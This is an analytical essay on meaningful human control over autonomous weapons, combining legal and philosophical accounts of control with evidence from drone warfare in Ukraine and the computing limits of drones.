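# Meaningful human control over military AI systems and what limits autonomy in practice

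## What it means for a person to control a weapon

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough information, time and power over a weapon's use of force to be responsible for it. The phrase dates from 2013 and grew out of worry about weapons that pick their own targets. States have argued over it since at the United Nations, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on particular kinds of arms. Many governments and campaigners accept the idea in outline but disagree about what it requires of a particular officer using a particular weapon.

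### One strike, divided into steps

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Lena Trabucco imagines a drone strike in the near future. AI software on an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place. It predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks the operators to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating when three seconds of good firing conditions remain. Two seconds later the drone fires, though no one has approved or refused the strike, and six noncombatants die.

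A person or a machine can perform each step of the attack: finding the vehicle, identifying the people in it as enemies, deciding to attack, steering the weapon to the target, striking, and assessing the damage afterwards. People performed most of these steps with the drones of a decade ago. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) described those aircraft as remotely piloted, with relatively little automation and a person in control of any weapons use. The imagined Reaper performs every step up to and including the strike, although its designers gave the operator a chance to say yes or no.

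An autonomous weapon system is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without further intervention by an operator. Selecting and engaging a target are known as the "critical functions". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, point out that the US defence department and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, use almost identical definitions. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how such a weapon works. Sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or weight. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a general description of a type of target such as the radar signature of a kind of military vehicle, and a match triggers the force. So the person who activated the weapon does not know which object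 will set it off, or exactly when and where.

A weapon can fit the definition without AI, as a landmine does. A drone that navigates by itself does not fit if a person picks the target, and neither does a missile that locks on to a target someone has already chosen and steers itself through the last part of its flight (terminal guidance). The ICRC also leaves out decision-support systems, software that gathers data and proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. Autonomy describes particular functions rather than a whole machine, so calling a drone "autonomous" is not very informative unless one names the function. An aircraft may be able to fly itself home but unable to fire without its crew, and some defensive guns fire by themselves in one mode but not in others.

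Soldiers and diplomats usually describe the operator's place by a loop. A person in the loop approves each attack, a person on the loop supervises and can stop it, and a person out of the loop can do neither after activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a finer scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which fits onto the loop like this:

| Who does what | The person's place |
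|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
| Software suggests several targets and a person chooses one | In the loop |
| Software selects a target and a person must approve it | In the loop |
| Software selects and engages; a person watches and can abort | On the loop |
| Software selects and engages within a mission fixed at activation | Out of the loop |

The label "in the loop" covers three quite different jobs, in which the person's part shrinks from searching for a target to merely approving one. The label can also be wrong. Trabucco's operator seemed to have to approve each strike, but was really a supervisor with a few seconds to object, because the software treated silence as permission. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) makes the general point that involving a person guarantees little when the system works at a pace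 and scale far beyond human abilities, which is the problem the word "meaningful" is supposed to address.

### What the law asks of the person

Much of the argument about control concerns three duties in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sets out these duties in a joint report of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

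Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Civilians may not be attacked unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and fighters may not be attacked if they are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality means that even when the target is lawful, the civilian harm an attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. Precaution means that before and during an attack, those responsible must do everything feasible to check what the target is, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be protected or the likely harm excessive. Applying all three to the Reaper's vehicle would mean asking whether the people in it were fighters, whether hitting them was worth the risk to anyone nearby, and whether somebody should have stopped the attack as the houses came closer.

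Machines have trouble with these duties for reasons beyond poor sensors. Proportionality requires a value judgement because civilian lives and military advantage have no common measure, but a weapon has only sensor measurements and a target profile. A target's legal status can also change between the last time anyone checked it and the strike, which may come much later with an autonomous weapon. A house is a military objective while troops use it and becomes a civilian object again once they leave.

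Some lawyers say an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects something. Boulanin and colleagues and the ICRC say it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that matches the target profile is in danger. If the attack begins at activation, a person is there to judge its legality, but must assess every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. If it begins at detection, the legal assessment is due when there may be no one making it. The ICRC's reading fits the treaty text better, since Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions assigns some of the duties of precaution to people, namely "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

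### From "human control" to "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a short critique of British policy by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. Ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But a 2011 defence ministry doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 recognised that both statements could be true, because somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission. A promise of "human control" alone therefore excludes almost nothing.

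Article 36 therefore proposed three conditions. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These conditions applied to individual attacks, because Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. Others who used the phrase "meaningful human control" soon dropped the restriction to individual attacks. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were now reading the phrase as control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks, and asked them to say which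 they meant.

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, proposed a much stricter standard, under which a commander would have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked perfect real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be recalled. Few attacks in any war have met the committee's standard, so failing to meet it does not distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones.

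Their own approach starts with a case in which a person clearly lacks meaningful control. The person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. The two authors then look at weapons in ordinary use, including missiles that pilots fire at aircraft they can see only through sensors, and ask how those pilots differ from the person with the light bulb. They arrive at three conditions for meaningful control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that their action is lawful. And designers, testers and trainers have made sure that operators can control the weapon.

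This standard is more usable than the robot arms control group's, but it cannot reveal anything wrong with existing practice because it is designed so that existing practice passes. Horowitz and Scharre say that a definition which rules out today's uncontroversial weapons is impractical. They also leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or just a principle for building and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. If it is a new requirement, a weapon that met every existing rule would still be unlawful without meaningful human control.

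Roff and Moyes (2016) gave a broader account of control in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva. They want technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; a user with accurate information about the aim, the technology and the setting; timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. They look for these before, during and after the fighting. Some of these requirements are loose, since "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system, as well as a human, may intervene. But they insist that control sit at the tactical level, where someone applies the law to a particular attack, and that a weapon not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. They fear that autonomy will otherwise broaden what counts as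 an "attack" until a single decision covers a whole campaign of strikes.

The US defence department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, instead refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz and Scharre's summary of the 2012 text lists the practical requirements behind the phrase: safeties in hardware and software, tests against adversaries who adapt, interfaces that trained operators can follow, limits on operating time, protection against tampering, and training. Their own third condition is much the same, and Article 36 has itself listed "appropriate" and "judgement" among the terms for the same or a similar idea. Still, a commander can finish exercising judgment before launch, whereas control suggests continuing influence over the weapon. "Appropriate" also lets the level vary with the circumstances,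 while Article 36 wanted a minimum for every attack.

Trabucco doubts that Article 36's conditions form a distinct standard, arguing that attackers already have a legal duty to gather information, that accountability comes after the event and does not change how the system behaves, and that requiring a person to start each attack gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. The point about information is fair. The objection about speed shows that control has a military disadvantage, but it does not show that a less demanding requirement would also provide control. Roff and Moyes had already argued that accountability works in advance, because people who expect to face consequences act differently.

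### Tracking and tracing

None of these lists explains why its items amount to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to explain this using the philosophy of free will. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to go outside and help a stranger, and still be unable to go. Because those reasons don't affect what the person does, the person lacks the control that responsibility requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat the weapon as part of the process by which people act, and set two conditions for the whole process.

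The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. If a commander would hold fire because children are present, the system must detect the children and hold fire, and it must do so dependably across a range of situations. They give the example of image software that separated wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers found that it was looking for snow in the background. Because it was tracking the snow and not the animal, it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

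Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. If the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, then no one is in control, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

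Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a person can control a weapon without being near the trigger in space or time, provided the weapon responds to the relevant reasons (the tracking condition) and someone is responsible for it in the right way. Control does not make an attack moral or lawful. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon that cannot obey the law to carry out an illegal attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty for that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the weapons of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if left to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured setting. The weak point of the account is the word "relevant". Users of the theory must make their own moral judgment about which reasons count, and whose, so two people can fully accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a given weapon meets it. The condition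 gives designers a goal, but an inspector would need a more definite test.

### Whether pilots have this control now

Merel Ekelhof, who studied military targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, questions whether operators today have the control that people speak of keeping. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), her article for the ICRC's law and policy blog, follows an F-16 pilot on a routine mission to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. The aircraft carries bombs that steer by satellite to fixed coordinates. Before take-off, other people have described the compound, estimated the harm to civilians, recommended the weapons and approved the target.

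The pilot loads the coordinates and flies within bombing range of the compound, very probably without ever seeing it. A computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb guides itself to the target. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law, and may have to leave even the damage assessment to someone with a better view.

That is uncomfortably close to the case of the person with the light bulb. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread over many people at many points, not that the mission was out of control. She adds that looking only at the operator and the weapon leaves out most of the decisions that matter. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says more bluntly that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) wants the analysis to start from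 how militaries choose and attack targets, and to use that to work out what people should do and what machines may do.

Her case seriously weakens any account that defines control by the last press of a button. It also challenges Roff and Moyes's claim that orders from higher levels cannot stand in for control at the tactical level, since nearly all the thinking in the F-16 mission happened higher up. But in that mission, several people examined a specific compound and its surroundings and judged that it was lawful to bomb it. No one makes that judgement about a specific target when a weapon patrols an area and strikes whatever fits its profile, however many people have worked on the plan. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly argue that control at the planning stage may be enough for targets that planners know in advance. They think it helps little with targets of opportunity, because the conditions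 that justified activating the weapon can change while it is still searching.

### Technical limits and chosen limits

The 2011 British doctrine note treated distinction and proportionality as difficult problems for a machine to solve, and expected the necessary AI in less than 15 years, by 2026. Article 36 disagreed that these were problems for a machine to solve, arguing that the rules have force because people who could break them choose not to, and that better software does not make a machine a person capable of that choice.

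Autonomy can be limited because the machine cannot do a task well enough (a technical limit) or because people decline, by preference, policy or law, to hand over a task that the machine could attempt (a chosen limit). Engineering weakens technical limits, usually gradually. Chosen limits depend on people's decisions, so they can remain however much the machine improves, or a single decision can remove them.

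Experts are divided in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven distinguish two objections. One is that robots of the near future will be unable to make the distinctions the law requires, and the other is that giving a machine control over life and death is wrong in principle, however advanced it is. At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, Boulanin and colleagues found one camp that saw technology as the only limit and another that believed the law demands human judgement whatever the machine can do. For now, both camps backed the same restrictions on how and where a weapon is used and on how people supervise it. They did so for different reasons, and the first camp's reason would no longer apply if the machines became good enough.

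Many actual limits are partly technical and partly a matter of policy. A government may forbid a weapon to fire on its own only because the software makes too many mistakes. If the software improves, that reason disappears, but the rule stays in force until someone repeals it. People also sometimes stop requiring human approval before the machine is reliable enough to operate without it. If the software on Trabucco's Reaper misidentified who was in the vehicle, that was a technical failing that engineers might one day correct, but someone had decided to let the drone fire if it received no answer.

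## How much fielded weapons do without an operator

For decades, ships and bases have had guns that can fire by themselves. The crew of a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied warships, can select an automatic mode in which the gun looks for objects with the speed and course of an incoming missile and shoots at them. The missile may be only seconds away, which leaves no time to ask for approval. Land versions protect bases against rockets and mortar shells. These guns fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, with a person on the loop because the crew can still switch them off. They cause less alarm than roaming weapons would because each guards one ship or base and shoots mainly at uncrewed targets.

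The drones in Ukraine move around and hit people and vehicles, but most do less by themselves than a Phalanx. Even the interceptors that Ukraine builds against Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones, may wait for an order. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced one that automates 95 per cent of an interception, from launch to impact. According to prm.ua's *Ukrainian drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheeds*, the operator still follows the incoming aircraft, picks one and gives the command to attack. The automated 95 per cent therefore excludes choosing the target.

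### Why the radio link keeps a person deciding

An ordinary attack drone sends video to a pilot, who steers it remotely until it hits something. The pilot has to look at the target because the drone has no software that can interpret the video. A person stays in the loop even without a rule requiring it, because the drone cannot steer itself to a target.

Three papers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, track changes in how much fielded weapons do without an operator. CSIS fellow Kateryna Bondar wrote or co-wrote all three. The latest, *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), calls the link between an unmanned machine and its operator a tether. Jamming, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut that link, and most unmanned machines then crash or drift off course.

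Jammers broadcast strong radio noise on the frequencies that drones use for control or satellite navigation. The earliest of the three papers, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), describes two kinds of Russian jammer. Portable ones protect a circle of about 200–300 metres around valuable equipment, so the pilot loses control of the drone on its final approach. Larger ones with their own generators cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones as well, according to the commander of Ukraine's unmanned forces.

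Hills, buildings and the horizon also block the signal. A drone has to descend to hit something on the ground, so the pilot may lose the picture just as the drone nears the target. Relay stations help where available. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, in which time a truck at 50 km/h travels about 30 to 40 metres.

Each of these problems gives engineers a reason to move a task on to the drone, whether or not its software is a good judge of targets. If software can hold a steady course, the drone may get through a jammed zone. If it can steer the last few hundred metres, a small jammer beside a tank takes effect too late. A drone that compares its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain doesn't need satellite navigation, and one that also finds its own target has no link left to jam. Autonomy would also let pilots launch from farther away, which matters to them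 because Russia's Rubicon drone centre has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. And it would let one operator run several strikes at once, which appeals to an army short of soldiers.

A drone that has lost its link, or has no antenna at all, may still be flying to a target that a person picked days earlier. Ukraine's long-range drones cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 km wide along the border, usually on planned routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. An operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, told CSIS that each mission comes with a plan of 15 to 20 pages that describes the target and sets out the flight minute by minute. As in Ekelhof's F-16 example, people other than the operator have studied the refinery or airfield before launch.

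### Fibre-optic cable

Armies also avoid jamming while keeping the pilot connected by using drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them. Video and commands travel through the fibre instead of by radio. Wire-guided missiles have used the same idea for decades. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) dates Russia's advantage in these drones from mid-2024. Russia and Ukraine were both having trouble with machine vision at the time, and both focused on making more fibre-optic drones instead. In mid-2025 Ukraine was still rushing to catch up with Russian production.

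The cable adds weight, leaves less room for explosives and limits how long the drone can fly (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). It also doesn't ease the shortage of pilots, since somebody still has to fly each drone to its target.

I think the popularity of fibre says a good deal about motives.

When the two armies could make drones resistant to jamming and still keep a pilot watching, they did so in large numbers, which suggests that they wanted reliability more than autonomy. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone can also call off the attack until the moment of impact, which is not possible with a drone that has locked on to a target and then lost its radio link.

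### Terminal guidance

The VGI-9 is a widely used Ukrainian guidance system for drones. The pilot flies to the area, searches the video for a target, confirms it and switches on the target lock. The software then flies the last stretch to the chosen point, and the pilot can adjust the aim slightly if the link to the drone still works. A similar module from a company called The Fourth Law uses one algorithm to follow the target and another to fly the drone.

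Russia's Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, tracks its target without further input once its operator has locked on. Bondar writes that its usual software follows contrast and movement without classifying the object, so only the operator identifies the target. If a civilian walks into view after the link is lost, the duty to call off the attack becomes harder to meet.

In March 2025 CSIS reported that autonomous navigation, above all in this last stretch, raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. One or two drones were often enough for a target that had previously taken eight or nine. These figures come from dozens of interviews Bondar held with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that the success rates were right,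 which is better evidence than a single seller's claim. But the rates are not based on a count of strikes, and some of the people interviewed make the equipment.

The reduction in drones needed per hit adds little independent support, because it follows roughly from the higher success rate. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs on average 1/*p* drones for one hit, which is about eight when *p* is 12 per cent and 1.3 when it is 75 per cent.

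The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. According to the same interviews, highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50 per cent of the time without the software, so guidance would roughly double their success rate, while a novice's might rise fivefold. Success here means hitting within a "reasonable radius", and a drone that reaches a tank but misses its weak point may disable the tank without destroying it.

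Other evidence from the same period is less favourable. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years told reporters in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked only moderately well on the small drones used near the front. The Institute for the Study of War cites this manufacturer and also describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

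In a more controlled Ukrainian trial described by prm.ua, drones from seven companies had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured target from at least 500 metres away and hit it without further help from the operator. Two hits in three attempts were enough to pass. A drone that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing such a test, so a pass would not confirm the figure of 70–80 per cent. Terminal guidance very probably helps, especially against jamming and with inexperienced pilots, but how much it helps is uncertain.

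### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg and a battery-powered range of about 40–60 km. Bondar concluded in April 2026 that it was likely a fully autonomous weapon and that Russia had used it in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took apart recovered drones found that those from June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, through which an operator could have reached them, while those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication. The drones carried a small commercial computer, reportedly with image-recognition software trained to pick out vehicles, infrastructure and people.

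In May 2025, a group of seven V2U drones reportedly left its planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. The drones have distinctive wing markings, and Bondar suggests that they may use these to recognise one another without radio, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

The later drones had no modem, so nobody could steer or recall them, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need a modem either. With its recognition software, a V2U may be able to find a target. Only the incident in May looks like drones choosing a target in flight, and V2Us still carried modems then, so an operator could conceivably have redirected them.

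The Institute for the Study of War described what seems to be the same drone in June 2025, without naming it. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six, and the drones needed no operator to authorise the final strike. Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian intelligence and technical specialists, who have the wreckage but belong to one side in the war. Even so, V2Us have probably attacked targets that no person picked, though it is much less clear how often they have done so or how well they selected those targets.

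### The "Terminator" test

The evidence for a Ukrainian equivalent is weaker. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a single battlefield test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which software searched an area and attacked whatever it recognised as a target. The operators had no video and could not intervene. The unit later sent piloted drones, which found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

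Nobody recorded the attacks, so the unit inferred from what it found that the ten drones were responsible. *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, reports that Kokhanovskyy was not there and that the defence ministry did not answer questions about the test. The date is also somewhat unclear. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test around mid-2024, but Kokhanovskyy connected it with a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Bakhmut, and the best-known one there took place in 2023.

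If the account is accurate, this was a clearer case of an autonomous weapon than the V2U, because the people who launched the drones chose only an area and the software chose every target in it. Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine had not used the technology more widely because the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, an article in another Ukrainian outlet, Главком, adds that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the prohibition. So in Ukraine, policy may be limiting the use of a weapon that developers can already build, at least in a crude form.

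### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The original report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026, The New York Times), relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and its software chose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

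Later accounts give the software a larger role. In International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the operators send the drone only to the "general vicinity" of the station. In OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, the drone selects the station independently. Kramer's version deserves the most weight because it is the original reporting, and in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of it, an operator also chooses the station. In that account, people decided to attack a civilian site and the software selected which part of it to hit.

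The drone also failed to hit whatever target its software had selected. Kramer writes that it crashed into a wall and exploded on the way to the station. The three deaths are therefore poor evidence of a machine selecting people to kill, but they do show what can happen when someone sends an explosive drone that nobody can stop into a city.

The evidence that no pilot was involved is fairly good. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals, and investigators found cameras but no antennas. Ukrainian officials said the computer was unencrypted, so they could see the stored terrain images and the code showing which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and the manufacturer confirmed what they were. But as Meduza notes, the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people,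 so the public must rely on the officials' account of what was inside it.

Whether this was an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the software only chose an aim point. If it was a propane tank, the software selected it as a type of object it had learned to recognise, which is close to the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon. Better recognition software would have helped the drone find the propane tank, but it would not have made the attack lawful if the station was a civilian object.

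Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these deaths were the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar told Kramer, more narrowly, that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. But Bondar's April report said that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties, so the claim that these deaths were the first depends heavily on counting only documented cases.

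Fedorov, by then out of office, said that Ukrainian forces were testing similar weapons, which select targets independently, in Russian-occupied Crimea, though no deaths were reported from those attacks.

### How CSIS changed its assessment

In March 2025 CSIS judged that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, mainly because the AI was not good enough. By April 2026 Bondar thought Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous system. In July, Bondar and Matt Mande wrote in CSIS's third paper that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" (autonomy on the machine itself) and that Russia had come closest, but later in the same paper they wrote that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems.

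Part of the change follows events, since V2Us without modems turned up only in the autumn of 2025. The rest comes from different definitions of "autonomy". In the March study, an autonomous system reaches its objectives with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. The July paper's definition is similarly demanding: a machine that receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack for itself. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon only has to select and engage targets by itself. A V2U could meet that definition and still fall well short of the other two. These differences help explain the July paper, but it still contradicts itself by calling the V2U "fully autonomous" in the same passage that says nobody has achieved full autonomy.

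People working on these weapons disagree in much the same way. Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. One developer it interviewed, who makes drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said both sides already had the capability but seldom used it. Another said systems that search, identify, decide and attack without supervision were still extremely hard to make reliable in large numbers.

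The directive's lower threshold is more useful for assessing human control, because a weapon can attack without anyone's approval long before it is capable or reliable. Poor software deters only armies that care about the mistakes it causes.

### How many drones work this way

Going by published numbers, weapons of this kind are still a small part of the war. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. "AI-enhanced" covers aids such as target recognition and terminal guidance, and does not mean that the drones attack without a person's decision. In 2025 the software company Auterion committed to sending Ukraine 33,000 AI "strike kits" by the end of the year, ten times its previous scale, according to EA WorldView. That would equip fewer than 2 per cent of a year's drones at the 2024 rate of production.

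Terminal guidance has spread further on the Russian side. Bondar reports that all mass-produced versions of the Molniya have basic AI functions. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025.

The best available figure for drones that may pick their own targets is the 30 to 50 launches a day from mid-2025. At that rate, Russia would launch 900 to 1,500 a month, while Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Such drones therefore probably made up less than 1 per cent of all drones used in the war. Their share may have grown since, because Russia has been testing autonomous drones against Zaporizhzhia since May 2026 and has launched them in waves.

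## Computing power on board

The most capable AI models run in data centres, on chips that each draw hundreds of watts. A drone can reach such a model only over a link that a jammer may cut. Bondar concludes that battlefield jamming rules out reliance on remote servers, so the processing has to happen on a computer small enough for the drone to carry.

### Power, memory and price

The best-known small computers sold for robots are NVIDIA's Jetson modules, boards that combine a processor, a graphics chip for AI work and shared memory. The most powerful, the Jetson AGX Thor, draws up to 130 watts, compared with 575 watts for a high-end desktop graphics card. On an electric drone, the computer and the motors usually share a battery, so a computer that draws more power shortens the flight. Nearly all the power the computer uses turns into heat, and the metal or fans that remove it add weight.

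Memory speed is a less obvious problem. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates that running the same robot model once would take at least 108 milliseconds on the desktop card and 340 on Thor. On paper, Thor does slightly more arithmetic per second, but its memory supplies only 273 gigabytes of data a second, against 1,792 for the desktop card, so its processor spends much of the time waiting for data.

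The wait arises because a neural network is largely a long list of numbers, called parameters, and the processor has to fetch them from memory whenever it runs the network. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, which Thor needs about 51 milliseconds to read once. The processor normally reads the parameters once for every token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes, so an answer of 100 tokens would take at least five seconds. A data-centre chip with memory 30 times as fast could produce the same answer in under 0.2 seconds.

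The model also has to fit in the module's memory. According to *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025), a Jetson Orin NX, a smaller module with 16 gigabytes of memory, has only about 13 gigabytes free once its background software is running. The 14-gigabyte model would not fit without compression.

Price matters more for a drone that flies only once. The Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, and about $5,000 with better cameras and a satellite link. The Fourth Law's guidance module, which includes a camera and a small computer, costs around $50 to $100. An army that spends more on each drone gets fewer of them. These constraints are much weaker on an aircraft the size of a Reaper, which has far more power available and is meant to return.

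### Delay

A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres during a 0.1-second onboard calculation and 60 metres during a 2-second exchange with a remote model. In both cases, the answer is based on the scene as it was before the delay. A circling drone can usually wait, but one already diving at a target 60 metres away would receive the remote model's answer on impact, too late to turn aside for someone who had just walked into view.

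Remote computing can be faster than this. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) modelled the speed of onboard and remote computers running vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movement commands. A fairly small model would need at least 53 milliseconds per decision on Thor. A data-centre chip reached over a good 5G connection would need 28 milliseconds, including network time. With an ordinary 4G connection and a distant data centre, the delay would rise to 273 milliseconds. These are best-case figures. On a real graphics card, well-optimised software ran at about 73 to 83 per cent of the predicted speed.

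Jiang and colleagues conclude that remote computing is usually faster unless the network is extremely poor. Such networks are rare for civilian robots but normal near the front in Ukraine. A remote computer can also run a much larger model that reasons better, but the robot can't use it when the link is lost. A designer who expects jamming therefore has to rely on the weaker model on board.

### What a smaller model loses

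Engineers can shrink a model by giving it fewer parameters, by removing those that contribute least (pruning), or by storing each one less precisely. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the 14-gigabyte model to about 3.5 gigabytes and cut the time needed to read it by three quarters.

Size is a poor guide to speed when models differ in design. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open vision-language-action models on Thor and found that one call took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. Parameter count explained at most 15 per cent of the variation. The slowest model was 53 times slower than another of similar size because it writes its commands as text, generating 208 tokens one after another. Two models that write out reasoning before acting spent about 91 per cent of their time on it.

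Among models of the same design, larger ones are much slower. Jiang and colleagues estimate that Thor could make 19 decisions a second with a model of 2.7 billion parameters, but only about two with 16.7 billion. An engineer can avoid much of the delay by choosing a small model that produces its commands in a few steps, but such a model lacks the size and explicit reasoning that might help in an unfamiliar situation.

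Which abilities a small model loses also depends on its training. Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LiteVLA-H*, ran a model with only 256 million parameters on a Jetson AGX Orin, the generation before Thor. It produced a steering command in 51 milliseconds and a one- to three-sentence description of the scene in 150 to 165 milliseconds. A version trained only to steer succeeded in 84.2 per cent of its tasks, compared with 83.1 per cent for a version also trained to describe images. But the steering-only version scored 0.42 out of 1 for interpreting aerial scenes, while the other scored 0.80.

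The software became slightly better at steering and much worse at reporting what was in view. A developer who tested only the steering would have no reason to object, but an operator would want those reports to notice that something was wrong with a target. Williams and colleagues add that speed does not prove competence in flight, and a conventional autopilot still has to keep the aircraft stable.

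Ukrainian developers have largely settled for narrow models. CSIS reported in March 2025 that they train small models on small datasets, so the software can run on cheap chips and be retrained quickly when Russian equipment or camouflage changes. Processing video at 30 frames a second leaves little time for elaborate analysis, because the computer has about 33 milliseconds for each frame of millions of pixels. At the time of the report, the AI on board Ukrainian drones was limited to basic recognition and tracking.

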